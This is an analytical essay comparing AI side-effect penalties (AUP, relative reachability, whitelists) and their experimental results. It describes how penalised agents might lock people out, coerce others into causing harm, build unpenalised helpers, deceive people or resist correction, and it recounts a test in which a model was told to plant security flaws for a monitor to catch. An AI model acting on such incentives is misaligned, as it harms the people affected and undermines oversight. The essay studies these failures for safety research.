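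Adding auxiliary goals improved AUP's results in the gridworlds but not in SafeLife, where one goal worked well and four or eight worked badly. The SafeLife result is surprising if AUP works because many goals together approximate the correct one, since more goals should then help. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern lowers the attainable utility of almost any goal, so one is enough. That would explain why one goal works, but not why more goals do worse. Poorly learned Q-values may be part of the reason, since the richer auxiliary rewards they tried were harder to learn.

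They also tried replacing the autoencoder with a random weighting of the picture's pixels. This reduced side effects only slightly on three tasks. On append-spawn, it reportedly cut them by 48% while matching AUP's reward. However, the passage reporting this also lists it among the methods that did extremely poorly on that task, so the figure needs checking.

The penalty weight had a narrow useful range. With a final weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. An agent that stands still is safer than one that causes widespread damage, but a designer would have to find the useful range again for each new kind of world.

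### Paying for every departure from the start

The Naive condition resembles an empty whitelist. At each step, it penalises the agent roughly in proportion to the number of cells that differ from their starting values. It uses no auxiliary goals or autoencoder, yet it protected the green cells better than AUP did on prune-still-easy and append-still.

Part of that success comes from how the study measured side effects. In a static world, the green cells would have stayed where they were, so any damage to them is also a change from the starting state. The Naive penalty therefore tracks the hidden score closely, whereas AUP's penalty has no such link and has to reach the same result indirectly.

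The condition failed on append-spawn, where yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did. The world drifted away from its starting state, and the agent was penalised for all of the drift. It wandered erratically and usually got no reward. Even in the static worlds it got less reward than AUP, because it was penalised for harmless changes such as moving a crate that it could have put back.

It would be a mistake to read these results as a trial of Turner's learned whitelist against AUP, because the two schemes differ in several ways:

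- A learned whitelist would contain the changes that the task needs. If a demonstration showed someone building gray cells or removing red ones, the agent could do the same for free, whereas the Naive agent paid for doing its job.
- An agent with a whitelist pays once for breaking a vase, but the Naive agent goes on paying until the world matches its starting state again.
- Pushing a crate across the floor costs nothing under a whitelist of kinds of object, but the Naive agent pays for every cell that this changes.
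- A demonstration in the changing world would show yellow cells appearing, which would put that change on the list.

A learned whitelist might therefore have earned more than the Naive agent on every task, but it might also have done more damage. Green cells die naturally in some patterns, and if a demonstration showed this, the whitelist would let the agent kill green cells without penalty. None of the study's five conditions tests this.

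A more recent method comes closer to a whitelist. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables of their environment, and penalises them for changing any other variable from its starting value. The chosen variables can change without penalty, like the features that Zhang and colleagues let their robot change. The designer sets one overall weight and divides it by each variable's range, so that a variable that runs from 0 to 100 doesn't count for more than one that runs from 0 to 1. The method still uses the starting state as its baseline, so it still risks clinginess.

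### Setting the weight while the agent works

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the penalty weight or its schedule in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change as the agent works. Their penalty, like AUP's, sums absolute differences from a safe fallback action, but it can compare any scores, such as a small language model's ratings of a proposed action. The agent picks the action with the highest utility after subtracting the penalty.

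After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and adjusts the weight:

**new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)**

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose α is 5% and η is 0.3. A harmful action raises the weight λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so λ is steady when exactly one action in 20 does harm.

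Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

**α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n**

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The bound needs no assumption about which situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. With λ₀ at 0, λ̄ at 3 and the same α and η, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The guarantee is loose at first and tightens with time.

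The weight needed depends on how much the scores for a harmful action differ from the fallback's. If the action offers at most 0.5 more utility than the fallback, and its scores differ by at least 0.1 in total, a weight of 5 is enough to rule it out. If they differ by only 0.01, the weight must be 50. AUP has the same problem when a harm barely changes how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals. The weight that would prevent the harm may also stop the agent from doing anything else.

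Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts the weight of the penalty, with ordinary AUP, which keeps it fixed. They built a gridworld where an agent crosses a field to reach a goal and does harm whenever it enters a cell with animals in it. There are many more animals in summer than in winter. When both agents did harm on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, the one with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed weight earned 62. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent visited 19 cells and once stood still for 33 steps in a row, while the adjustable-weight agent visited 36 cells and did more harm. In a summer run, the adjustable-weight agent did less harm and also waited less.

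This is a reasonable demonstration that a fixed weight works poorly in a changing world. It provides little support for AUP's original idea, because the designers had already specified what the agent should protect by making each of the eight auxiliary functions penalize harm to one of the eight species in the field.

Overman and Bayati also tried the method on 300 real software problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three patches for each problem and secretly instructed it to plant a security flaw in about half of the most thorough patches. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch ten times after seeing only a few of the project's files. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without a penalty.

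With the penalty, the system solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without it. Always choosing the least ambitious patch would have solved 12.0%, so the system met the target mostly by giving up the benefit of the better patches. At a target of 25%, it solved 19.7% and accepted sabotage in 21.0% of cases.

The guarantee also requires a fallback that is always harmless and someone to recognize each harm soon after it happens. Delayed reports only slow the method down, but a harm that nobody reports never raises the weight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average. An automatic controller also doesn't remove the danger that Armstrong and Levinstein saw in lowering the weight step by step, because it lowers the weight after every harmless action and raises it only after damage.

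### AUP as one safeguard among several

Turner says the dissertation offers no reliable way to prevent an AI from seeking power, though AUP does reduce the AI's impact. The dissertation also proves that, in a range of situations, an agent does best under most reward functions by staying switched on and keeping its options open. An agent with a small penalty and a large reward at stake may still resist correction.

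*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) therefore gives AUP a supporting role. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. Their weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a safety score.

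The impact score adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe everything. It compares each auxiliary function's expected value under the agent's beliefs before and after an action. Suppose one auxiliary function is 1 when the off switch works and 0 otherwise. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.5, the function's expected value falls by 0.4. Averaged with three other functions that don't change, this gives a penalty of 0.1.

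This version compares beliefs, so it may penalise the agent for learning something new, as Turner's whitelist does. It also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is. That is convenient in a one-round game, but a room with people in it changes even when the agent does nothing.

Nayebi proves that such an agent waits for human approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth and takes an action with no measured impact. The last result requires the weight on impact to be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task reward and c is the smallest impact the agent must avoid. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, the ratio must exceed 200. This is much stricter than any penalty the SafeLife agent could work under. In a complicated world, nearly every useful action changes some attainable utility slightly, so an agent with these priorities could end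 up standing still too.

Nayebi argues that current language models could supply the impact score with little computation, by measuring distances in a latent space. This works at the length of a chat, around 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. Agents now in use often work for that long, so the problem is still unsolved for most of the cases where a limit on impact would matter.

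Other researchers have begun to question whose options a penalty should protect. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda on groups of AI agents, points out that AUP preserves the future options of a single agent. When many agents depend on one another's work, it proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to step in. It recommends starting with models small enough for researchers to list every dependency, as the first AUP study started with a crate and a corner.

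## Which design catches side effects that nobody foresaw

A designer can fail to foresee a side effect for different reasons. One designer knows that the agent will carry hot pans but doesn't think of it scorching a table. Another gives the agent a model of the world that can't represent the data on a hard drive. A design that prevents the first kind of side effect may not prevent the second.

No published experiment appears to test either whitelist against relative reachability or AUP. Turner compared the learned whitelist with plain Q-learning, and Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions. Turner and colleagues mention the strict whitelist in their first AUP paper but don't test it. The Naive condition in SafeLife, which penalises every departure from the starting state, only distantly resembles a whitelist. We therefore have to compare the designs mostly by working through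 their rules.

### Six kinds of surprise

In the table, the learned whitelist uses its basic penalty, without quotas. Both impact penalties use the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts long enough to reach the harm.

| Side effect | Learned whitelist | Strict whitelist | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known object, unlisted change:* a hot pan scorches a table | Catches it if "scorched table" is a category | Catches it if the table's surface is a feature | Catches it, because the agent can't remove the mark | Catches it if an auxiliary goal depends on the table |
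| *Harm outside the ontology:* a magnet wipes a hard drive | Misses it, because the drive is still a drive | Misses it unless the data is a feature | Misses it unless the states include the data | Misses it unless an auxiliary goal depends on the data |
| *Delayed harm:* the agent sets a vase on a moving belt | Catches it when the vase breaks, if the agent is still running and tracking it | Catches it if the model predicts the fall | Catches it through the rollout | Catches it through the rollout |
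| *Listed change, wrong quantity:* an agent shown how to fell one dead tree fells an orchard | Misses it, because "tree to logs" is free | Catches it, because each tree needs its own permission | Penalises the first few trees and hardly any after that | Depends on the auxiliary goals |
| *Reversible harm:* the agent turns off the heating on a cold night | Catches it if "on to off" is unlisted | Catches it if the heating is a feature | Barely registers it | Barely registers it |
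| *Harm to others only:* a tall agent leaves the salt where a shorter person struggles to reach it | Misses it, because the salt is still salt | Catches it if the salt's location is a feature | Barely registers it | Misses it unless an auxiliary goal depends on the shorter person |

Whitelists are meant to catch surprises like the scorched table. The designer needs a way to describe a scorched table but doesn't have to think of hot pans. The strict whitelist does best overall in the comparison table, though nearly every entry in its column depends on somebody having listed the right feature. For that reason, Krakovna and colleagues call the approach promising but not general.

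### Too much of a permitted change

Suppose the orchard has forty apple trees. Turner's quotas don't protect them, because a quota limits only unlisted changes. Under the strict whitelist, each permission covers only one tree, but it is broad. Once the user lets the robot change a tree's condition, the robot may prune the tree or cut it down.

Relative reachability penalises felling trees without any list, but each further tree adds less to the penalty. Suppose the wood from each tree earns the agent 1 point, the penalty weight is 10, and each of the orchard's forty trees is either standing or felled. Felling the first tree puts half the states out of reach and adds 5 points to the penalty. The second adds 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the total for all forty is just under 10. The agent's best plan is therefore to clear the orchard, which leaves it 30 points ahead, even though felling only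 one tree would leave it 4 points down.

AUP with random auxiliary goals has the reverse problem. Suppose each goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of standing and felled trees, and the agent can stay in whichever reachable combination has the highest reward. If N combinations are reachable, that reward averages N/(N + 1). With three trees, N falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 as the agent fells them, and the average falls from 0.89 to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50, so each felling lowers it by more than the last. With forty trees, N starts at about a trillion, and felling the first one lowers the average by less than a trillionth. The agent could fell most of the orchard before the penalty became noticeable.

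An auxiliary goal of picking apples would work much better, since every felled tree would reduce the harvest, but someone would have to think of including that goal.

### What the agent's picture of the world leaves out

Turner concedes that the learned whitelist would apply no penalty if the agent passed powerful magnets over a hard drive, and that it isn't clear how to represent the loss of data even in a latent space. A full drive and a blank one look identical, so a space learned from pictures would put them at the same point.

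Relative reachability can catch a wiped drive without anyone labeling it as a side effect, but only if its states record what is on the drive. If a state is a camera image, wiping the drive doesn't change the state, so the method misses it. If a state is the complete contents of a computer, the method catches the loss of a photograph, because the agent can't recreate it. It also gives the same weight to the loss of any temporary file the agent can't recreate.

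AUP has a better chance of catching the loss indirectly. Suppose an office robot has an auxiliary goal of delivering parcels and reads the addresses from the drive. Wiping the drive would ruin its deliveries, which lowers that goal's attainable utility, even though nobody described the data as worth protecting. This works only if the agent has learned that its deliveries depend on the drive. A drive full of family photographs would still go unprotected, because the deliveries don't depend on it.

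Turner and colleagues suggest getting useful auxiliary goals from an agent's earlier jobs. A designer could train the agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reuse the values it learned when it takes on a more ambitious job. The agent would be penalized for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the widget machines. This is speculation, since the gridworld experiments used random goals, but it seems the most promising answer to unforeseen harms. The designer has to think of jobs people might want done, which is much easier than thinking of all the ways to spoil them.

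An agent's ontology can also change as it learns. Turner imagines a whitelist that omits "floor to tiles", so the agent incurs a penalty for breaking up a tiled floor. The agent later comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles. When it pulls one up, the tile is still a tile, so no object has made the unlisted change and the agent incurs no penalty.

Turner was at first fairly optimistic about this problem. After a change of ontology, the agent should give the same world the same score, whichever terms it uses to describe that world. But somebody must find the right translation between the old objects and the new ones, and Turner thought that even then it would be tricky to prove that the whitelist still worked as before.

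The same shift makes the relative reachability penalty badly scaled but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent can't re-lay flooring it has pulled up. Destroying the floor puts half the states out of reach when the floor counts as one object, and pulling up a single tile does the same once it counts as a hundred tiles. An auxiliary goal for AUP could lose its meaning, as a whitelist entry does, if its designer wrote it as a reward for "an intact floor".

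### The vase on the moving belt

Under the learned whitelist's basic penalty, an agent that puts a vase on a belt is penalized when the vase breaks, and a learning agent takes later penalties into account. With a discount factor of 0.99, an 8-point penalty counts as 7.8 points now if the vase breaks two steps later, and as 2.9 points if it breaks a hundred steps later. If the task ends before the vase falls, the agent receives no penalty.

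The agent must also keep track of the vase. Turner warns that an agent without a proper notion of object permanence could set something harmful in motion, look away, and then mistake the result for a new object when it looks back. It would not recognise the shards as the former vase, so it would detect no unlisted transition to penalise.

Krakovna's objection concerns a version of the whitelist that Turner proposed to fix clinginess. This version uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so it doesn't penalize the agent for changes other people make. But that baseline misses delayed effects, so it also doesn't penalize the agent for the broken vase. The agent is penalized only if the whitelist omits the change from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt".

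Whether that entry belongs on the list depends on where the belt goes. In a vase factory, the agent's job may be to put the vase on a belt that carries it to the next stage of production, but a belt in a house may end in mid-air, so that the vase falls off. The whitelist therefore has to contain accurate causal knowledge about each task, which Krakovna thought was a lot to ask. An agent would also have an incentive to cause damage through permitted changes whose consequences are hard to model.

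Turner accepted the objection to the proposal as written, and explained that the intended version would simulate events to the end, both with and without the action. That would catch the broken vase, but the causal knowledge would then have to be in the agent's model of the world instead of the whitelist.

Relative reachability needs the same knowledge. Its rollout catches the vase's fall only if the agent can predict it, and in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments the agent used a perfect model to make that prediction. The objection is still good, because the agent can use a model of how belts work in both the factory and the house, while a whitelist compiled for the factory would be wrong in the house.

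Turner worried that the learned whitelist would filter out very slow damage as noise. Exact versions of the impact penalties don't correct for noise, so small losses would add up. But in any large world the agent has to estimate its values, and the estimates contain errors.

Suppose AUP's estimates of attainable utility for an action and for the no-op are each too high or too low by 1 point, independently and with equal probability. For a harmless action, the two estimates differ by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, so the average penalty is 1 even though the true change is 0. If an action lowers the attainable utility by 0.02, the average penalty rises only to 1.01. Because the two penalties are almost the same, the agent has hardly any reason to prefer the harmless action.

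### When doing nothing is a disaster

Both penalties treat doing nothing (the no-op) as the harmless choice. That assumption fails for an agent driving on a winding road, because the car crashes if the agent stops acting. Relative reachability doesn't penalize that agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

AUP can create a worse problem by encouraging the agent to crash. Suppose an auxiliary goal's attainable utility is 10 if the car stays clean and on the road, 9 if the agent spills the coffee, and 0 if the car crashes. The penalty is the penalty weight times the absolute difference from the no-op, in which the car crashes. It is therefore 10 times the weight for careful driving, 9 times the weight for driving with spilled coffee, and zero for crashing. This gives the agent a small incentive to spill the coffee and a large one to let go of the wheel.

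Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task. In an earlier post for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna noted that a no-op isn't always available or meaningful. Lindner and colleagues argue that in some complex physical systems, comparison with inaction can give the agent a reason to stay inactive.

The danger can also come from the agent's own earlier work. Researcher Daniel Filan's collection of test cases for such methods includes one in which a system has nearly finished a nuclear power plant but hasn't built the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will soon start up and release radiation. In a comparison with doing nothing from this point on, building the safety features counts as a deviation from the normal course of events, which includes the release.

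The basic learned whitelist avoids this problem because it doesn't compare anything with a no-op. If "clean seat to stained seat" isn't on the list, the whitelist penalizes the driver for the stain, and it penalizes the crash too. Adding quotas would bring back part of the problem, because on a winding road they would cover everything a crash would destroy.

### Damage through another agent

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might avoid a penalty by building a second agent to do the work. AUP measures what the first agent could achieve, so a helper without the penalty could pursue the task by any means, as long as it left the first agent's abilities roughly unchanged. Building a helper would normally increase those abilities and so incur a penalty, but Armstrong argued that a clever enough agent could probably avoid this.

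With relative reachability, the baseline determines whether the penalty counts options destroyed by a helper that the agent built. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never built the helper, so any options the helper destroys count as losses. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can do nothing while the helper works. Both sides of the comparison then include the helper, so the difference is zero. A rollout that predicted the helper's later actions should catch these losses when the agent builds the helper, but a short rollout would end too early.

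The basic learned whitelist is harder to evade by using a helper, because it penalizes the agent for every unlisted change the agent observes, whoever makes it. The strict whitelist forbids any plan that leads to a changed feature, so it also covers changes made by a helper if the agent's model predicts what the helper will do.

### Harms that cost the agent nothing

Relative reachability and AUP look only at the agent's own options, and a person can suffer a good deal while those stay the same.

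Impact penalties can miss harm from actions that are easy to reverse. If an agent turns off the heating, it can turn it on again one step later. Turning it off therefore raises relative reachability's penalty by only 0.005 with a discount factor of 0.99, and by zero without discounting. Neither figure depends on how cold the family gets overnight. In the Future of Life Institute post, Krakovna acknowledged that people might care about some effects even when no future options are lost. For AUP, Turner and colleagues proved a limit that keeps the change in any auxiliary goal to at most 1 point here, whereas a permanent loss could approach 33.

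Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, tested what happens when the agent considers other people's prospects as well as its own. When it finishes its task in state s′, its reward includes an extra amount:

**α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)**

Here r is the agent's own reward for its final action, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the total reward that somebody else could then expect. P(V) is the probability that V describes that person correctly. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the other person's.

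In one test, an agent's cooking contaminates a shared kitchen with peanut. Wiping the kitchen down takes one extra step and is enough for most cooks, but a cook with an allergy needs it disinfected, which takes two. An agent with no extra reward left the mess. An agent that considered only its own future tasks, as in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method, had no allergy, so it only wiped the kitchen down, and the next cook still couldn't use it. The considerate agent disinfected it. In another test, the tall agent that considered only its own future tasks put the salt on the top shelf, so the next cook needed an extra step.

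These results show clearly that an agent's own options are a poor guide to other people's. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen harms, because somebody had already thought of the allergy, and the considerate agent started with no uncertainty about what the next cook needed. The comparison also left out the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues' full method compares the agent's results with, though including one wouldn't have given the agent any information about the allergy.

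Some harmful side effects change only what people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) divides them into false beliefs, ignorance and harmful true beliefs. If an agent eats the cake in the fridge, the owner still believes there will be cake after dinner. If it changes somebody's password, that person no longer knows how to log in. If it truthfully tells someone that the shopping mall is open during a pandemic, that person may go there and get infected.

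They extended the considerate agent to handle such cases by replacing V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. The history matters because people act on what they have seen, whatever the real state of the world. In a small simulated kitchen, the person couldn't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The table gives the reward the person lost because of what the robot had done:

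| What the person does | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person can see everything | Robot that considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for dishes, checking both cupboards if necessary | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks for utensils, checking both cupboards if necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for dishes in the usual cupboard only | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the kitchen when the floor is wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
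| Goes to the fridge, near a cupboard of expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The ordinary robot put everything in whichever cupboard was quickest for it. The robot that assumed the person could see everything chose the cupboard nearest to a person who already knew where things were. Both robots knocked over the wet-floor sign and left the cupboard open, so the person found the expired food and ate it. The third robot took four extra steps to put things back where they belonged, two more to go around the sign and one more to close the cupboard.

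A strict whitelist could produce the same behaviour without any theory of belief. If the robot must restore the dishes, the sign and the cupboard door before it finishes, the person will find everything as expected. Relative reachability would penalise the misplaced dishes or the open door little or not at all, since the robot could easily put them right. The whitelist works only if the kitchen starts out in good order, and it wouldn't extend to Bob's assistant, which does harm by speaking, without moving anything.

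Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand and list accurate models of human belief as an unsolved problem. Their robot also avoids creating a false belief only when the belief would lower the person's reward, so it would freely deceive people in ways that don't lower their reward.

### Turner's change of mind

By 2019 Turner no longer thought that a measure of impact should start from changes in the world. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, which Turner wrote as TurnTrout (2019), concludes that impact happens to agents, because what matters is how an event changes their ability to get what they want. One argument is that jumbling up stars nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone. Another is that a person who received a $20,000 bonus would find it just as significant if they had no idea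 what anything was made of.

Turner also listed counterexamples to the idea behind the learned whitelist, that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are. Losing one's keys, being locked in a room and going blind are all serious, but they can happen without any object becoming a different kind of object. Few people would mind a vase turning red, even though the vase has changed.

These examples are strong evidence against the whitelist as an account of what impact is. They support AUP less strongly, because they concern people's abilities, while AUP as Turner's teams tested it measures the agent's own ability to reach goals. For example, a robot that locks someone in a room may not lose any abilities itself.

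A commenter called riceissa gave the best reply, arguing that an AI would need a detailed understanding of what people value and how they see the world to work out how much an action affects them. Changes of state seem easier to calculate. And if researchers taught an AI human values in that much detail, it isn't clear what a separate measure of impact would add.

Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, answered that a measure of impact can tolerate more error than an objective can. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong objective might cause a catastrophe, whereas slightly wrong auxiliary goals might still protect most of what people care about. Turner agreed, adding that the theory was meant to explain why people find events important. The approach Turner found most promising wouldn't need to learn human values. This is a reasonable defence of AUP, but it gives up the claim that AUP measures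 impact on people directly. It relies instead on the hope that the agent's abilities and people's abilities will rise and fall together, which they didn't do in the example of the kitchen with the peanuts.

Measuring people's prospects directly also creates a risk of deception. The researcher John Wentworth asked whether an AI should preserve what people can really attain or what they expect to attain. If it preserves their expectations, it can succeed by deceiving them. Turner agreed and gave the example of an AI that distracts a person who is about to realise they are driving towards a cliff, because the realisation would lower their expectations. Turner accepted that the formal theory wasn't yet good enough to use as an AI's objective.

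Ricardo Meneghin defended impact measures based on the state of the world. He argued that a useful agent doesn't represent every atom of air, so its model of the world already gives more weight to what matters. That may hold for a household assistant that deals with people all day, but it is less convincing for a specialised system, which could do its job with a model that leaves people out.

Filan questioned the argument's whole method and suggested starting from situations in which an AI might do something bad, then looking for what they have in common. Turner replied that the intuitions were clear enough to start from, and that discussing test cases before knowing what you want tends to mix up different concerns.

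One of Filan's own cases suggests that the state of the world still matters. A system has to cool a data centre on a planet where almost anything it does will shift the weather. It can cool the building normally, or it can steer hurricanes over industrial countries to stop those countries from emitting greenhouse gases. The number of hurricanes stays about the same, so counting them wouldn't detect the steering. If the system's model covered the houses and the paths of the storms, a learned whitelist would penalise the second plan for every house the storms flattened, and relative reachability would penalise it if the system couldn't rebuild the houses. AUP would catch it only if enough of the auxiliary goals depended on those countries.

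## Which design leaves other people free to change the world

The system that steers hurricanes interferes with other people because doing so helps with its task. A penalty on side effects can also give an agent a reason to interfere. Turner's basic whitelist penalizes the agent for every unlisted change it observes, including changes other people make, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping people from making them.

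### Why the agent gains by holding things still

Suppose a robot does the laundry while a family is at home, and its whitelist covers little besides dirty shirts becoming clean. It will see the family make six unlisted changes in the kitchen, such as slicing a loaf, and at a penalty weight of 10 it will lose 60 points for them. Locking the family out takes two steps, at 1 point each, and makes one unlisted change, "unlocked to locked", so the robot would lose 12 points instead of 60.

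Lowering the weight doesn't solve this. Locking the kitchen raises the robot's score at any weight above 0.4, but the weight has to be above 2 to stop the robot from breaking a vase on a shortcut that saves 2 points. Any weight that protects the vase therefore also rewards the robot for locking out the family.

In the extreme case, which Turner calls stasis, the agent's easiest way to avoid penalties may be to put everything that could change into protective storage before doing its task. Turner's one consolation was that such an agent should have no incentive to use people as raw material.

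It is also hard to say which changes an agent is responsible for. Turner lists ways to cause a forest fire, from lighting it to persuading someone else to light it to setting off a long chain of events that leads someone to light it. People feel less responsible when the cause is less direct, but Turner suspects this is mostly because they can't foresee the results. An agent that could foresee all the results would have no obvious point at which to stop counting them as its own.

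The strict whitelist avoids the question only because Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody but the agent changes the features. Without that assumption, their rule is more restrictive than Turner's because it forbids every state in which a locked feature has changed. If the door's position is a locked feature and a child might open the door, the robot has to stop the child or report that it has no safe plan.

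### Demski's objection

Abram Demski considered clinginess the whitelist's most damning fault. He argued that adding a safeguard to an AI whose goals are already good shouldn't make those goals bad. A robot that wanted what the family wanted would let them slice bread, but adding the whitelist gives it a reason to lock the kitchen to stop them. A powerful enough agent might try to take control of everything it could ever reach, to install devices that prevent change.

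Turner suggested in the whitelist post that clinginess might not matter if the agent's reward were nearly right and the penalty sensibly scaled. A robot whose reward included 100 points for the family's freedom wouldn't sacrifice that freedom to avoid a 48-point penalty. This works only if the designer has already put the family's freedom into the reward, and designers want a whitelist because they expect to leave such things out.

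Demski also saw a dilemma in choosing which effects to penalise. If the penalty covers only the immediate effects of the agent's actions, the agent has no reason to prevent every vase in the room from falling over after it has finished. If the penalty covers later effects too, the agent has a reason to hold everything still, or to make the world look as if it had never done its task. Demski's example is an agent that cures a patient of a fatal disease and then kills the patient. The agent gets its reward for the cure, and the killing avoids penalties for the unlisted changes the patient would have caused over the following decades.

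### Leaving out what would have happened anyway

Another commenter on the whitelist post proposed fixing this by adding the inaction baseline, so that the agent is penalized only for unlisted changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing. The family slices the loaf whether or not the robot does the laundry, so the robot is no longer penalized for the slicing and has no reason to lock the kitchen.

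The repair fails when people react to what the agent does. Suppose the robot clears the kitchen table, and a daughter uses the space to cut up paper for a collage. She wouldn't have done so if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized for the cut paper. Next time it has a reason to hide the scissors or leave the table covered in plates. Similarly, an agent that cures a patient is penalized for everything the patient does after recovering, because none of it would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

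Turner argued that people want to be free to respond to the agent, not only to do what they would have done without it. The inaction baseline protects only the second freedom. One reader suggested that an AI of this kind might find a cure for cancer and keep it secret, because telling anyone would lead to many people being cured. The same reader worried that the AI might manipulate people into staying calm if it expected them to react drastically to its work.

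It is also harder than it sounds to work out what would happen if the AI did nothing. Turner pointed out that if a new AI did nothing, people would conclude that the design didn't work and try another one. The baseline would then include whatever the next AI did, and if that AI was similar, it would be running the same simulation about its own successor.

### Turner's three cases

Two weeks after the whitelist post, Turner tried to separate a machine's effects from a person's in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018). The argument assumes that the machine can identify every relevant agent, which Turner thought would be hard, and can perfectly predict what each would do in any circumstances. Even with these abilities, dividing responsibility for the effects isn't easy.

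Turner begins with a machine that makes one choice and then does nothing. It can press a button that razes a city and earn a thousandth of a point of reward, or it can leave the button alone. The simple comparison with inaction works here because whatever happens only if the machine presses the button, immediately or later, is its effect.

In the next case the machine and the person both act many times, but earlier actions don't change which actions are available later or what effects those actions have. The person can now watch the machine and respond. Suppose the person sees the machine press its button and decides to press another one, which breaks a vase. Under simple inaction the person would never have pressed that button, so the machine is penalized for the vase. Turner's remedy is to compare against an odd world in which the machine does nothing, yet the person behaves *as if* it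 had carried out its plan. The person then presses the second button and breaks the vase in both worlds, so the machine isn't penalized.

The remedy fails when earlier actions can change the effects of later ones, as they can in real life. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, where the person can reach it, and the person decides to break it. In the comparison world, the machine never pushed the vase, so the person still tries to break it but can't reach it. The machine therefore receives a penalty for the person's decision.

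Turner compares the worlds one step at a time. At each step, the machine simulates taking its next planned action and then stopping, and also simulates stopping just before that action. Both simulations must also leave out anything the person chooses to do afterwards, so that the machine isn't penalized for the breakage. The machine is then penalized for moving the vase if that isn't on the whitelist. By the time the person breaks the vase, it is already within reach in both simulations, so the breakage cancels out.

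Another correction is needed for effects that the machine later prevents. If the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, a simulation in which the machine stops after the push still shows a broken vase. Turner therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when the machine carries out the whole plan.

Under the resulting rule, the number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people. The rule also closes a loophole in Turner's earlier quotas, which let an agent break two vases because a storm would have broken two others. Under the new rule, an agent avoids a penalty only if the same thing would have happened to the same object at the same time anyway.

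### Restraining people or working through them

The rule solves clinginess, but the machine can now avoid a penalty by getting a person to do the damage, which Turner later called scapegoating. It can threaten people if it can only communicate with them, or coerce them more directly if it can act on them physically.

Turner concluded that these measures lie on a continuum. At one extreme, the agent is held responsible for everything people do in response to it, which gives it an incentive to restrain them, while at the other it is responsible for none of it and has an incentive to work through them. Designing for the second extreme amounts to assuming that people are incorruptible. To find a good place in between, a designer would have to distinguish a machine that forces somebody at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which somebody decides to break a vase.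 Turner doubted that anyone could do this without making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Turner suspected that a solution might use something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result according to what each player adds on average. The simplest version doesn't help with this example, because if the vase breaks only when the machine acts and the person strikes, each gets half the responsibility, whether the machine's action was a threat or a harmless push.

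The step-by-step rule does seem to pass Demski's test. Turner expected a machine with good goals to keep those goals, and to protect objects from other people only where its own plans depended on the objects. But because of the workarounds, a machine with bad goals would also keep its goals, and a safeguard matters most for that machine.

Krakovna, replying to the post, agreed that an incentive to manipulate people looked very bad, but was less sure about the other end of the continuum, where the agent puts people in stasis. Stasis is a large effect, so an agent held responsible for people's reactions might just avoid influencing them too much. This objection is fair for impact measures in general, but it doesn't solve the problem for the learned whitelist. The whitelist tracks kinds of object, so stasis mostly counts as no change, since a person locked in a room is still a person and a loaf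 that nobody slices is still a loaf. Turner didn't know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own work.

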